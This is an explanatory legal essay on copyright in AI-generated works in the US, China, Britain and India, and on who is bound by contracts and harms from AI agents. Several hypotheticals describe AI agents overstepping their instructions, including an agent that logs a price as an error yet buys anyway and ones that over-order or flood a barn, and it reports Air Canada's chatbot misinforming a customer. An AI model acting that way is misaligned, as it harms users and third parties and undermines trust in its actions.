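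The Copyright Act of 1976 doesn't define "author", so in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Judge Millett (2025) inferred from the rest of the statute that an author must be human. An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, which requires the ability to own property. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and a widow, widower or child can inherit some of the author's rights. Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. Machines can't own property, have heirs or form intentions, and wherever the Act mentions them, it treats them as tools that people use.

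Millett argued that these provisions, taken together, make sense only if authors are human. She didn't treat any one of them as decisive, since married women in the nineteenth century wrote books that qualified for copyright even though the law didn't let them own the copyright. The Copyright Office had also held before 1976 that authors must be human, and Millett inferred that Congress had adopted this view.

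Thaler's lawyers answer on their website, Artificial Inventor, that the law has accepted companies as authors for more than a century. An employer does count as the author of what its staff create at work. But the trial judge held that this rule only decides who owns an existing copyright, and that the machine never had a copyright to transfer.

On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it. The ruling covers only works to which no human contributed, because that is how Thaler described his to the Copyright Office. He later argued in court that he was the author, since he had made and used the machine, but the judges refused to consider this because he hadn't raised it with the Office. Few people who use an image generator would say they contributed nothing. Some other countries protect works with no human author.

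### Control over the expression

For works in the middle of the scale, the main guide is the U.S. Copyright Office's January 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. It relies on an old distinction between ideas, which anyone may use, and the way somebody expresses them. For example, anyone may write about a murder on a train as long as they don't copy Agatha Christie's sentences. A person must control the expression to be an author.

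Under this test, prompts alone aren't enough. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) quotes the report's conclusion that they "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectable ideas". If someone asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the software picks the words, rhymes and structure. The user is like a customer who tells a painter what to paint. Rewriting the prompt many times doesn't change this, because the Supreme Court held in a 1991 case about a telephone directory that hard work doesn't earn a copyright.

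Copyright can protect other human contributions. If a person feeds in their own drawing and it remains visible in the result, they keep their rights in the drawing. They can also claim copyright in their creative selection or arrangement of the machine's output, or in their creative changes to it.

The Copyright Office's test therefore depends almost entirely on who chooses the means, which is one of the five dimensions of autonomy. A user who sets the goal, watches every output and rejects hundreds of them has supervised the machine closely but is not an author. The same supervision would count heavily in a negligence case.

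### A comic book and a slice of cheese

Kristina Kashtanova wrote the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and generated its pictures with Midjourney, an image generator. The Copyright Office registered the whole book in 2022, then learned how Kashtanova had made the pictures and reopened the case. Kashtanova said the pictures came from trial and error with "hundreds or thousands" of prompts. In 2023 the Office decided that Kashtanova was not the author of the pictures. It replaced the registration with a narrower one covering the text and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the text and pictures.

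A rival publisher can't reprint a page of the comic, but it can probably copy a single picture from that page onto a poster.

*A Single Piece of American Cheese* has no text and was entirely AI-generated, so it tests the same principle within one image. Kent Keirsey, head of the AI company Invoke, started with a generated picture of a woman with a fractured, glass-like face. He then selected one region at a time, had the software regenerate it, and chose among the results. He made about 35 of these edits, one of which added the slice of cheese melting on her hair. The Office first refused to register the image, but registered it on 30 January 2025 after Invoke sent a time-lapse video of how it was made.

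Keirsey's registration covers his selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-made material, but not the material itself. Someone else could presumably copy the cheese, but not the whole composition. The number of prompts matters little, because Kashtanova wrote hundreds and got no rights in any picture, while Keirsey's 35 edits were enough for registration because he chose and arranged the parts.

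### Dividing the work instead of classifying it

If a work contains more than a trivial amount of material that the applicant didn't create, the applicant must state that the claim excludes it. This duty is older than AI. For example, someone who publishes a new edition of an out-of-copyright novel with their own illustrations must exclude the novel. A brief statement is enough, and the Office doesn't ask which tools were used or how much of the work each one made.

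With the disclaimer, the Office doesn't have to decide whether a comic book as a whole was made by a human or a machine. Each element is still either protected or not, but the protected share of a work can grow gradually with the human contribution. A novelist who generates one chapter of twenty with AI, for example, keeps full rights in the other nineteen. In Kolber's terms, this makes copyright much smoother than a rule that accepts or rejects the whole work.

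Applicants must disclaim AI-made material only if there is more than a trivial amount of it. The U.S. Copyright Office has acknowledged that future cases may be harder to decide. According to its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 court brief, the Office has registered thousands of works created using AI.

### Allen's 624 prompts

The Office filed that brief against Jason Allen, whose picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won an art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Allen entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times and received four candidate images each time. He picked one, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it.

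Allen's application didn't mention AI, but the Copyright Office found out because the prize had made national news. When it asked to see his prompts, he gave only a general description, saying that disclosure could be like explaining a magic trick. The examiner agreed that his edits added "new creative authorship" and offered to consider registering them if he disclaimed the rest. He declined, the Office refused the application, and he sued in September 2024.

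Allen relies on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, an 1884 Supreme Court case about a studio photograph of Oscar Wilde. The company that copied it argued that a camera only records what is in front of it. The Court held that the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, was the author because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and drawn out the expression he wanted. According to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), Allen argues that he likewise used a machine to produce a picture he already had in mind. He also argues that the law requires only minimal creativity, that accidents have always been part of making art, and that the Office is policing artists' methods.

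The U.S. Copyright Office agrees that using a machine doesn't prevent someone from being an author, but it argues that Sarony decided what the viewer would see. Allen's prompts, as he described them, covered elements such as genre, tone, colour and composition. He didn't claim to have specified how many people would appear, what their dresses would look like or where the light would come from.

The Office also gave evidence that Midjourney followed instructions loosely at the time. A prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears produced four different rabbits, several with their ears up and one with an ear missing. Midjourney warned in its documentation that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. The Office took Allen's 624 attempts as evidence that he had little control over the output.

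This is persuasive about the 2022 version of Midjourney. Allen's comparison with photography is harder to dismiss if the photographer is a tourist with a phone rather than Sarony in his studio. The phone sets the focus, exposure and colour, yet the tourist gets a copyright by tapping the screen, and nobody asks them to disclaim the phone's automatic settings. The Office can reply that the tourist chose where to stand and when to tap, and that the copyright doesn't cover the cathedral in the background. Even so, the law can accept a very small human contribution from a photographer.

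The law on selection also has an odd result in Allen's case. If he had arranged a dozen of his 2,496 images in an album, he could probably have claimed copyright in the arrangement, as Kashtanova did, but he chose only one image and so had nothing to arrange.

The Office's argument may not hold for newer tools. There was no evidence in the record that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the last one, so he could only accept or reject each image as a whole. The Office expressly left out of its analysis newer models, released from early 2025, that let people revise an image in plain English. A user can ask one to keep the face, change the sleeve and move the lamp. That is close to what Keirsey did by marking regions, and the Office will have to decide whether it matters that the user did it in words.

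Allen filed his final arguments on 27 February 2026, and Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described the case as pending on 28 May. The court had apparently still not ruled in early December. If Allen wins, the court will probably send his application back to the Office for reconsideration instead of registering the picture itself.

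A newer case tests the disclaimer. Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and told an AI tool to render it in the style of Vincent van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office repeatedly refused to register the image, and he sued in May 2026. IP & Media Law Updates points out that it isn't clear what he should disclaim, since he took the photograph and chose the style. The software presumably supplied the brushstrokes, but no one can separate them from the photograph.

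### Who made the copy?

A similar question arises in infringement cases. A person can infringe copyright without meaning to, but many American courts hold them directly liable only if their own "volitional conduct" caused the copy. The rule comes from a 1995 case about Netcom, an internet provider whose servers automatically copied a user's posts. The judge ruled that running a system that worked as designed was not enough to make Netcom directly liable.

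In 2008 a federal appeals court in New York applied the rule to Cablevision, which let its cable customers record programmes on the company's own servers. The court held that the customer who pressed the record button made the copy, much as a copy shop's customer does when using its photocopier. But in 2014 the Supreme Court held that Aereo, which streamed broadcast television whenever a subscriber clicked, was itself performing the programmes because it closely resembled a cable company.

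Suppose Ben asks an image generator for a toy spaceman and gets a close copy of a famous film character. He could be liable for infringement, because under the Cablevision ruling he may be the person who made the copy. But he doesn't own a copyright in the image, because under the Copyright Office's test he is not the author of any part of it.

The two results are consistent because copying, unlike authorship, takes no creativity, but they fit together awkwardly. If the software determines how Ben's idea is expressed, as the Office argues against Allen, then Ben didn't choose to copy that character. The film studio could use the same reasoning to argue that the company running the generator should be liable for the copy.

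The volitional-conduct rule works well for a recorder with a button, where a human command leads directly to a particular copy. It is harder to apply to an AI agent. Suppose Ben asks an agent to build him a website overnight, and it takes a photograph from another site. Ben didn't tell it to copy a photograph, and the agent's provider didn't know about the job. A court would have to decide whether Ben's general instruction satisfies the rule.

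### Code and text that an agent has rewritten

In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a federal appeals court held that a woman who had told programmers what a program should do and how it should sort data was not an author, because she had written none of the code. The U.S. Copyright Office cites the case against Allen, and it fits a manager who describes features to a coding agent even better. But human programmers or their employer own the code they write and can sell the rights, whereas nobody owns code that an agent writes without enough human input.

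Suppose Elena and a coding agent build a 10,000-line booking program, of which she writes 1,500 lines and the agent writes the rest. A rival copies a 2,000-line module that contains 100 of Elena's lines. When American courts compare programs, they commonly filter out the unprotected parts first, which here removes the agent's 1,900 lines. Elena has to rely on her 100 lines and any creative choices she made in organising the module, so she may well lose even though the rival copied a fifth of the program.

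This version of the case has a clear answer. Suppose instead that, before the rival copied anything, the agent had reorganised the whole program, renaming Elena's functions and merging them with its own. The agent was logged in as Elena, so the version history shows her name on every change to the code. She can't reliably say which of the 2,000 lines are hers. A disclaimer of "AI-generated code" would be accurate, but it wouldn't show which lines the agent wrote.

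The same problem arises with text, where the order of work matters. If a journalist writes an article and asks an agent to polish it, she owns her draft, and anyone who copies the polished version probably copies whatever survives of that draft. If the agent writes the draft and she polishes it, she can claim only her changes. The two processes could produce the same article with very different protection, and after several rounds of each, it may be unclear which process produced the text. One recent proposal on liability for AI agents would avoid this difficulty by no longer separating human from machine contributions.

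Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that companies using AI to write most of their software are documenting what their engineers contribute and keeping humans involved in high-value projects. They are also relying more on trade secrets. Trade secret protection doesn't depend on who wrote the code, but it covers Elena's program only as long as rivals can't get hold of it, which rules out code that runs in a customer's browser.

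### Who has to prove what

The Office examines about half a million applications a year and depends mostly on what applicants tell it. Someone registering a long program normally submits only the first and last 25 pages of code, and nothing on those pages shows whether a person or a machine wrote them. The Office caught Allen because he was famous, but fame will not help it identify machine-written code in dental software.

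| Stage | Who has to show what |
|---|---|
| Applying for registration | The applicant identifies the author and disclaims AI-made material |
| Challenging a refusal | The applicant shows that the Office acted unreasonably or unlawfully, using the evidence the Office had |
| Suing a copier with a certificate | The copier has to disprove that the registered material is valid and belongs to the owner |
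| Suing a copier after a refusal | The claimant proves authorship without help from a presumption |

The third row depends on a presumption that applies if the owner registered the work before publishing it or within five years afterwards. The presumption covers only the registered material, so Kashtanova's certificate doesn't support a claim to any of the Midjourney pictures.

This gives applicants a reason to say nothing about AI and get a certificate for the whole work. The main deterrent is that a court can disregard the certificate if the owner knowingly gave false information that would have led the Office to refuse registration. But in 2022 the Supreme Court held that an owner who makes an honest mistake about the law doesn't knowingly give false information. An owner who sincerely believed that detailed prompts made them the author could therefore keep the certificate, although someone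 accused of copying the work could still try to show that a machine made the part in dispute.

*A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes a dispute over the copyright in Tung Tung Sahur, a popular internet character that somebody made with seven prompts. He is a wooden stick with a face and a baseball bat. Mementum Lab claims rights in him. Do Big, a company that uses him in a video game, sued instead of paying for a licence, arguing that AI-generated material has no copyright. Mementum Lab has to stress the human's control in order to be paid, whereas Tesla stressed it in the Miami trial to avoid paying for the crash.

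Showing that a machine could have made a work doesn't help a copier. Reed Smith's *This is not the defense you're looking for* describes a case in which a defendant tried this argument against Vedros, who owned a human-made work. The court ruled for Vedros, remarking that the defendant might just as well have sculpted Michelangelo's *David*. The defense depends on who actually made the work. A person could make one of two identical pictures and a machine the other, so the proof has to come from records of how the work was made.

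The owner usually has those records. The copier can ask the court to order the owner to produce prompts, drafts and version history, but can't recover what the owner never kept. Under the EU Product Liability Directive, a company that fails to disclose relevant evidence as required faces a presumption against it. An American copyright owner with a registration certificate instead starts with a presumption in their favour, and missing records leave the copier with less evidence to rebut it.

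## Computer-generated works in China and Britain

Chinese courts expect anyone who claims copyright in an AI-made picture to show the choices behind it, so missing records hurt the owner there, though they can help an owner in the United States. In Britain, a work with no human author has belonged since 1988 to whoever arranged for its creation, but the government now proposes to abolish that rule.

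### A portrait and its settings

In February 2023 a user named Li made a portrait of a young woman at dusk with Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator, and posted it on the social media platform Xiaohongshu, labelled as an AI illustration. Days later a blogger named Liu used the image, without its watermark, to illustrate a poem, and Li sued. According to Lin (2025), in *Protecting AI-Generated Images as Works of Fine Art in China*, the Beijing Internet Court's judgment in *Li v. Liu* (2023) was the first in China on who, if anyone, is the author of an AI-generated image.

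Li gave the court a video that repeated the process:

1. Li downloaded two models that other people had published, to steer the style of the picture.
2. Li typed about 25 terms for what the picture should show, including the hair, the evening light and the type of film, and more than 100 for what it should leave out.
3. Li chose settings, including the seed, a number that fixes the random pattern from which the generator starts, and produced a first image.
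4. Li reduced the influence of one model, then changed the seed by one, then added terms such as "shy" and "coolpose". The fourth image was the one Liu copied.

Chinese law protects original "intellectual achievements". The judges accepted that the software had drawn nearly all the lines and colours, but they still found the portrait original because Li had designed the subject through the prompts, arranged the composition through the settings and refined the result. They would judge each case separately. The more a request differs from other people's, and the more precisely it describes the picture, the more the result expresses the user.

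The Beijing Internet Court rejected the comparison of an AI user to a painter's customer, which the U.S. Copyright Office accepts. The judges reasoned that a painter has a will of their own and adds their own judgments, but current AI models have no free will, so the user is the only possible author. They also ruled out the model's designer, who had made the tool but not the picture.

Some of Li's choices seem to be weak evidence of authorship. Li copied from an online forum almost all the terms for what to leave out of the picture. Changing the seed from 2692150200 to 2692150199 produces a different picture, but nobody can predict how it will differ, so changing the seed is more like rolling dice again than moving a lamp. The judges could answer that Li also chose which result to keep. However, choosing from 2,496 images didn't help Jason Allen in the United States.

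Li had asked for 5,000 yuan and an apology, and got the apology and 500 yuan (about $70), the statutory minimum.

### When the user can't show the process

Two other courts then sided with users. In Changshu, the judges logged into the Midjourney account of a user named Lin and checked its prompt history, the National Law Review reports. Lin, who had repeatedly changed the prompts and edited the picture in other software, won. In Wuhan, a court protected an image after linking it to the keywords and adjustments of its creator, Wang, according to China Daily. Technology's Legal Edge's *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (2025) notes that Chinese courts had accepted copyright in AI-assisted texts as early as 2019.

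According to China Law Insight, a court in Zhangjiagang became the first Chinese court to refuse copyright protection to AI-generated pictures when it decided *Feng v. Dongshan Company* on 19 March 2025. Feng had used Midjourney to make three pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs with a jelly-like texture. She posted them with her prompt to interest furniture makers, according to *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A man named Zhu later sold a similar chair.

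When the judge asked Feng to repeat the process, the same prompt produced a completely different picture, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright*. The court decided that the chairs were mainly the machine's work, partly because the output was random and partly because Feng had little evidence of her own creative choices, PYMNTS reports. It also refused to protect the prompt.

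The Beijing Internet Court became stricter too. In a later case, a claimant named Zhou had no records from when the picture was made and offered a re-creation produced during the lawsuit. The defendant said that he and Zhou had both worked on the prompts. SLW's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* reports that the court dismissed the re-creation as an "after-the-fact simulation". Zhou had used the software's function for describing pictures in words, which showed what was in the picture but not the original prompts.

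Li's video was also a re-creation, but it used Li's actual prompts and settings, and Liu had no evidence against it.

These courts asked whether the claimant could show creative choices, and a claimant who couldn't do so lost, so the courts never had to say what percentage of a picture a human must contribute. This puts the burden of proof on the user, who is best placed to keep the evidence. Someone who made more choices than Li but no longer has their account history could still lose.

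However, repeating the process is an unreliable test of how far the user controlled the result, because a good match only shows which inputs led to the picture. With the same model, settings and seed, Stable Diffusion will normally produce the same picture for anyone, so a stranger could reproduce Li's portrait without making any creative choices. Feng's failure may have more to do with how Midjourney handles randomness than with how much she contributed.

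Users who know that courts reward revision can also pad the record by generating ten needless versions before keeping the first. An original log such as Lin's is harder to fake than a video made for trial, but it wouldn't show that the revisions were pointless.

The Beijing court sometimes puts the burden on the platform instead of the creator. One of its selected AI cases, summarised in China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence*, concerns platforms that use algorithms to detect and remove AI-generated content. The platform must give a reasonable explanation for its decision, particularly when the user can't reasonably be expected to have proof of writing the text. In both situations, the party that controls the relevant records or software bears the burden.

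All of these are decisions of trial courts, and none of them binds the others.

### Britain's separate class

The *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* has a special rule for a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work that a computer generates when "there is no human author". Section 9(3) treats the person who undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. Copyright in such a work lasts for 50 years from the end of the year in which it was made, compared with the author's life plus 70 years for ordinary works.

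Suppose a woman makes a picture in 2026 and dies in 2076. Under British law, if she is its author in the ordinary sense, the copyright lasts until the end of 2146. If the picture is computer-generated, the copyright lasts only until the end of 2076, and her heirs lose 70 years of protection that would probably be worth very little. In the United States, she would have no copyright in a computer-generated picture.

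Lord Young, then trade secretary, presented the law as the first in the world "to deal specifically with the advent of artificial intelligence". According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers wanted people to invest in AI with confidence. They were thinking of valuable material such as weather maps and statistical data, which other rights now often protect.

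Courts have rarely considered the section. The main case is the England and Wales High Court's *Nova Productions Ltd v Mazooma Games Ltd* (2006), about coin-operated pool games. An artist had drawn some of the images in Nova's game, and the software combined them into new frames as people played. The judge held that each frame was computer-generated and that Nova's designer had made the necessary arrangements, as CMS's *Computer software copyright* explains. The player wasn't the author because he had only played the game.

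Someone who types a prompt is a bit like the player, who triggers pictures that somebody else's software draws, and a bit like the designer, who decides what the pictures should show. The UK Government thinks the author will usually be the person who enters the prompt. The company that trained the model could argue that it made the more important arrangements. No court has decided which of them is the author.

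### An original work without an author

The Act protects only "original" works. In 1988 English courts asked mainly whether the work came from its maker's own skill and labour. Under the influence of EU law, they now ask whether the work is the author's own intellectual creation, reflecting their personality and creative choices. The Court of Appeal applied this test in 2023 in *THJ v Sheridan*.

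Section 9(3) covers only works without a human author, but the originality test seems to require one, because a picture with no human author can't easily reflect its author's personality. Ong (2025), in *The UK's Curious Case of Copyright for AI-Generated Works*, writes cautiously that the section "purports" to offer protection.

The UK Government doubts that a court would hold that the section never applies, since Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect. A judge could ask, for example, whether the picture would count as original if a person had made it. But nearly any picture that isn't a copy would pass that test, so the originality requirement would exclude very little.

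### The plan to remove the right

Between December 2024 and February 2025 the government consulted on keeping, clarifying or removing the rule. Fewer than half of all respondents answered the questions about it. Of those who answered online, 78% opposed keeping it. Many were artists and others in the creative industries, who feared that protected AI output would flood their markets. OpenAI said removing the rule wouldn't affect it because it doesn't claim copyright in what its models produce.

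The stronger evidence for removing the rule was that no one seemed to need it. The government found little sign that people used it. It argued that copyright exists to encourage work that wouldn't otherwise be made, and that AI output now costs almost nothing to produce. The United States and China have no such rule, yet they attract more AI investment than Britain.

The Beijing judges had argued the opposite, that copyright should encourage people to create with the newest tools. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because the British government would keep protection for AI-assisted works that express a human's creative choices, and Li might well have argued that the portrait was one.

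On 18 March 2026 the government proposed to remove the protection unless evidence of its value appeared, and to keep monitoring its use in the meantime. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026) describes removal as likely but deferred. Section 9(3) was apparently still in force in early December 2026.

Removal would have uneven effects. Under a separate rule, a sound recording has copyright however little creativity went into it, so somebody who generated a song and its cover picture would still own the recording but might own nothing in the picture. Britain would also face the questions that American and Chinese courts already face, because the owner of an AI-assisted picture would have no fallback protection if the evidence of human choices was weak. Some respondents suggested keeping a fallback but shortening it to between two and ten years, which would better match the effort involved.

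### The same picture in Delhi

India has a similar rule, under which the author of a computer-generated work is "the person who causes the work to be created". Stephen Thaler applied there to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, the picture that American courts had refused to protect. He again named his machine as the author, this time calling it DABUS, and himself as the owner.

The Registrar of Copyrights, Unnat Pandit, rejected Thaler's application in August 2026. Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* that Pandit accepted the picture as original but held that Thaler had caused its creation by designing the system and choosing its training and inputs. "Autonomy in execution is not synonymous with conception of a work," Pandit wrote. The application failed because Thaler would not unconditionally name himself as the author.

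Thaler appealed. Thyagarajan reports in *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author* that the court will next hear the case in March 2027. If Pandit's reading survives the appeal, India will avoid the British puzzle by accepting that a work can be original even when a machine executes it. The case will not settle who "causes" a picture when one person builds the system and another writes the prompt, because Thaler built the system himself and there was no prompt.

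### One image in three countries

Iris runs a café in Leeds. In December 2026 she asks an image generator for a lighthouse made of teacups. She tries again, asking for dusk, and a third time, adding a red boat. Each prompt produces one new picture. She keeps the third, doesn't edit it, and prints it on her menus. A company copies the picture onto mugs and sells them in all three countries.

| | China | Britain | United States |
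|---|---|---|---|
| Does Iris have copyright? | Possibly, but her case is weak | Probably, while section 9(3) remains | No |
| What decides it? | Whether she can prove enough creative choices | Whether she made the arrangements, and whether the picture counts as original | Whether she controlled the expression, which prompts alone don't show |
| What should she keep? | Her prompts, settings and all three pictures | Proof that she generated the picture, and when | Records wouldn't rescue this picture |
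| How long would it last? | Her life plus 50 years | Until the end of 2076 | Not applicable |

In China, her three short prompts are closer to Feng's single prompt than to Li's long prompt lists and settings. Her best argument is that she added the dusk and the boat, as the account history shows, but she left the design of the teacups, the angle and the colours to the software. She would almost certainly lose without that history.

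In Britain she could first claim to be the ordinary author. If a court rejected that claim because she had contributed too little, that finding would support her claim under section 9(3). The mug company would have to attack the picture's originality or argue that someone else had made the arrangements.

Suppose Iris asks an AI agent for a café logo and goes to bed. Overnight the agent writes 30 prompts, adjusts the settings and picks the best result. The log looks more impressive than Li's, but the agent made the choices. A Chinese court that counted revisions would wrongly credit those choices to Iris, so it would need to know who wrote each prompt. As with Elena's program, the account history may not show that.

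Section 9(3) works better here because, if neither version has a human author, it doesn't matter how Iris and the agent split the choices. She started the job in both cases. The remaining dispute would be with the company that runs the agent, which could argue that it arranged far more than she did. A contract could settle which of them owns the logo, and many AI companies already disclaim any rights in what their systems produce.

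## Software that contracts and decides for others

If the agent that designed Iris's café logo overnight also ordered 500 mugs printed with the logo, she would normally have to pay for them. Contract law treats the order as hers, even though she didn't choose the mugs or the price and learned of the order only in the morning. Under this autonomy-neutral rule, a machine's act counts as its user's, whether the machine followed a fixed instruction or planned the whole purchase itself.

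### Electronic agents

American lawyers wrote the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model text for state legislatures, with much simpler programs than today's in mind. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14, as it appears in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, lets two "electronic agents" form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. A program and a person can also form one, for example when a customer clicks a button knowing it will complete a sale.

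An electronic agent is a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a human reviewing it. The definition covers both a 1999 program that reorders stock when a shelf runs low and Iris's agent. The name is slightly misleading, because in ordinary law an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal, and who may exceed the principal's instructions. The drafters' commentary describes the electronic agent as a tool and makes its user responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw programs that would act autonomously and left courts to adapt the definition.

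The Act lets people escape some of their own mistakes in dealing with someone else's program. If a customer types 11 instead of 1 and the shop's website gives no chance to correct it, the customer can cancel by reporting the error promptly and not using the goods. A customer whose own agent orders 11 by mistake has no equivalent right.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) updated the rule in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which has no legal force until a country enacts it. The UN Information Service (2024) describes it as covering AI and deals between machines. The Model Law defines an automated system as one that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". The system may be deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, or non-deterministic. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a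 procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose.

Article 8 adds that the other side can't rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If Iris's agent orders 50,000 mugs for a café with twelve tables, the supplier should probably realise that something is wrong. If it orders 500 instead of 50, she will probably have to pay. This exception depends on what the two sides could expect of each other, so a court can apply it without measuring the agent's autonomy.

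### Trades at 250 times the market price

The leading case on mistakes between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software. On 19 April 2017 several programs interacted badly:

1. Quoine had failed to update part of its system after changing some passwords. Its own quoting program stopped placing orders, and few orders remained on the exchange.
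2. B2C2's software could no longer see enough orders to calculate a price. It used a fallback its programmer had set, and offered to sell ether at about 10 bitcoin each. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.
3. Some of Quoine's customers had borrowed to trade. Its software treated the fallback price as the market price, decided that these customers no longer had enough collateral, and automatically bought ether to close their positions.
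4. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the market price it would have received about 12.

Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued, pointing out that under the exchange's terms a completed order was irreversible.

Quoine relied on unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can undo a contract if one side was mistaken about something fundamental and the other side knew it. The customers said they had believed the exchange had safeguards against trades at abnormal prices. The trial judge accepted this, according to Kingsley Napley, and then had to decide whether B2C2 had known of their mistake. Nobody at B2C2 was watching when the programs made the contracts, so he looked at what the programmer had known and intended.

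The Court of Appeal agreed by four judges to one that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains that the court asks whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer, and whether the programmer acted to take advantage of that. The trial judge had considered the programmer's state of mind only when he wrote the software. The appeal judges extended the period until the programs formed the contract, so a programmer who later learned of the problem and left the software running could not rely on having been unaware of it when he wrote the software.

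B2C2's programmer had deliberately chosen the 10-bitcoin price to protect against trading without reliable market data. The majority found that he had not been trying to exploit anyone's mistake. They also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange worked, not about a term of the contracts.

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades. Since nobody knowingly pays 250 times the market price, such a trader would have concluded that something had gone badly wrong.

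### When nobody wrote the behaviour

The majority's approach suited the software in the case. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) explains that the court was considering deterministic programs. The programmer had entered the number that caused the dispute, and a court could ask him why. The trial judge compared such programs to a kitchen blender and expected the law to develop for AI that might be said to have a mind of its own.

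Suppose Owen tells a shopping agent to find him a good camera and goes to bed. A retailer's pricing software lists a €2,400 camera at €24. The agent writes in its log that the price looks like an error and buys the camera anyway. The agent's behaviour came from training on a large amount of text, so no programmer wrote a rule for underpriced cameras. The developer's staff have never heard of this retailer.

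| Whose knowledge counts? | Result |
|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Nobody knew of the mistake, so Owen probably keeps the camera |
| Owen's | He was asleep, so he probably keeps it |
| A reasonable buyer's | The price was obviously wrong, so the retailer can probably cancel |
| The agent's, as shown in its log | The agent identified the error, so the retailer can probably cancel |

Under the programmer test, Owen does better the less anyone knows about what his agent is doing. A test based only on what Owen himself knows has the same fault, because he could protect a bargain by not reading the log.

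Mance's approach seems best for AI agents. It needs only the price and the surrounding facts, which both sides can usually prove, and it gives the same answer whether the buyer was a person, a simple program or an agent. Treating the agent's log as knowledge has some appeal because the law already attributes a human employee's relevant knowledge to the employer. But the log may not reflect how the agent reached its decision, and developers could protect their customers by making agents log less.

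Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law would raise similar questions, but the retailer would also have to show that it could not reasonably have expected its software to list the camera at €24. That would be hard if the software had made similar mistakes the month before.

### The airline and its chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could book at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. According to a page linked in the answer, the airline didn't give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, and Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes online.

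The tribunal decided for Moffatt in February 2024. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the key passage. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. The airline may not have meant to claim that much, but it didn't explain its argument. The tribunal said the chatbot was just part of the website, and that it made "no difference whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot".

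Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation. According to Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*, he had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care and carelessly gave him false information, and that he relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada pointed out that he could have read the linked page. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was more reliable than another. It awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

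Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used. The tribunal didn't need any, because the airline was responsible whether the chatbot chose from prepared answers or composed its own. Arguing about the chatbot's autonomy would have required expert evidence costing many times what Moffatt was owed. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the facts were simple, since the airline's software had answered one of its customers on its own website.

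### The defence that California removed

California has put the same idea into a statute covering most kinds of harm, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which Assembly Bill 316 added and which has been in force since January 2026. Defendants sued over harm from AI they developed, modified or used may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The definition of AI covers systems with any level of autonomy, so a court can reject the argument without deciding how autonomous the system was.

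The statute expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or organisations. Suppose a vineyard uses an AI agent to run its irrigation pumps. One night the agent opens a valve, and water ruins $200,000 worth of furniture in a neighbour's barn.

| The vineyard's argument | Can it make this argument? |
|---|---|
| The agent decided by itself to open the valve | No |
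| A burst water main had already flooded the barn | Yes, this is about causation |
| Nobody could reasonably have foreseen a flood | Yes, but it is a weak argument about a pump near a barn |
| The neighbour had blocked the drain | Yes, this is about the neighbour's own fault |
| The developer had released a faulty update | Yes, this is about another company's fault |

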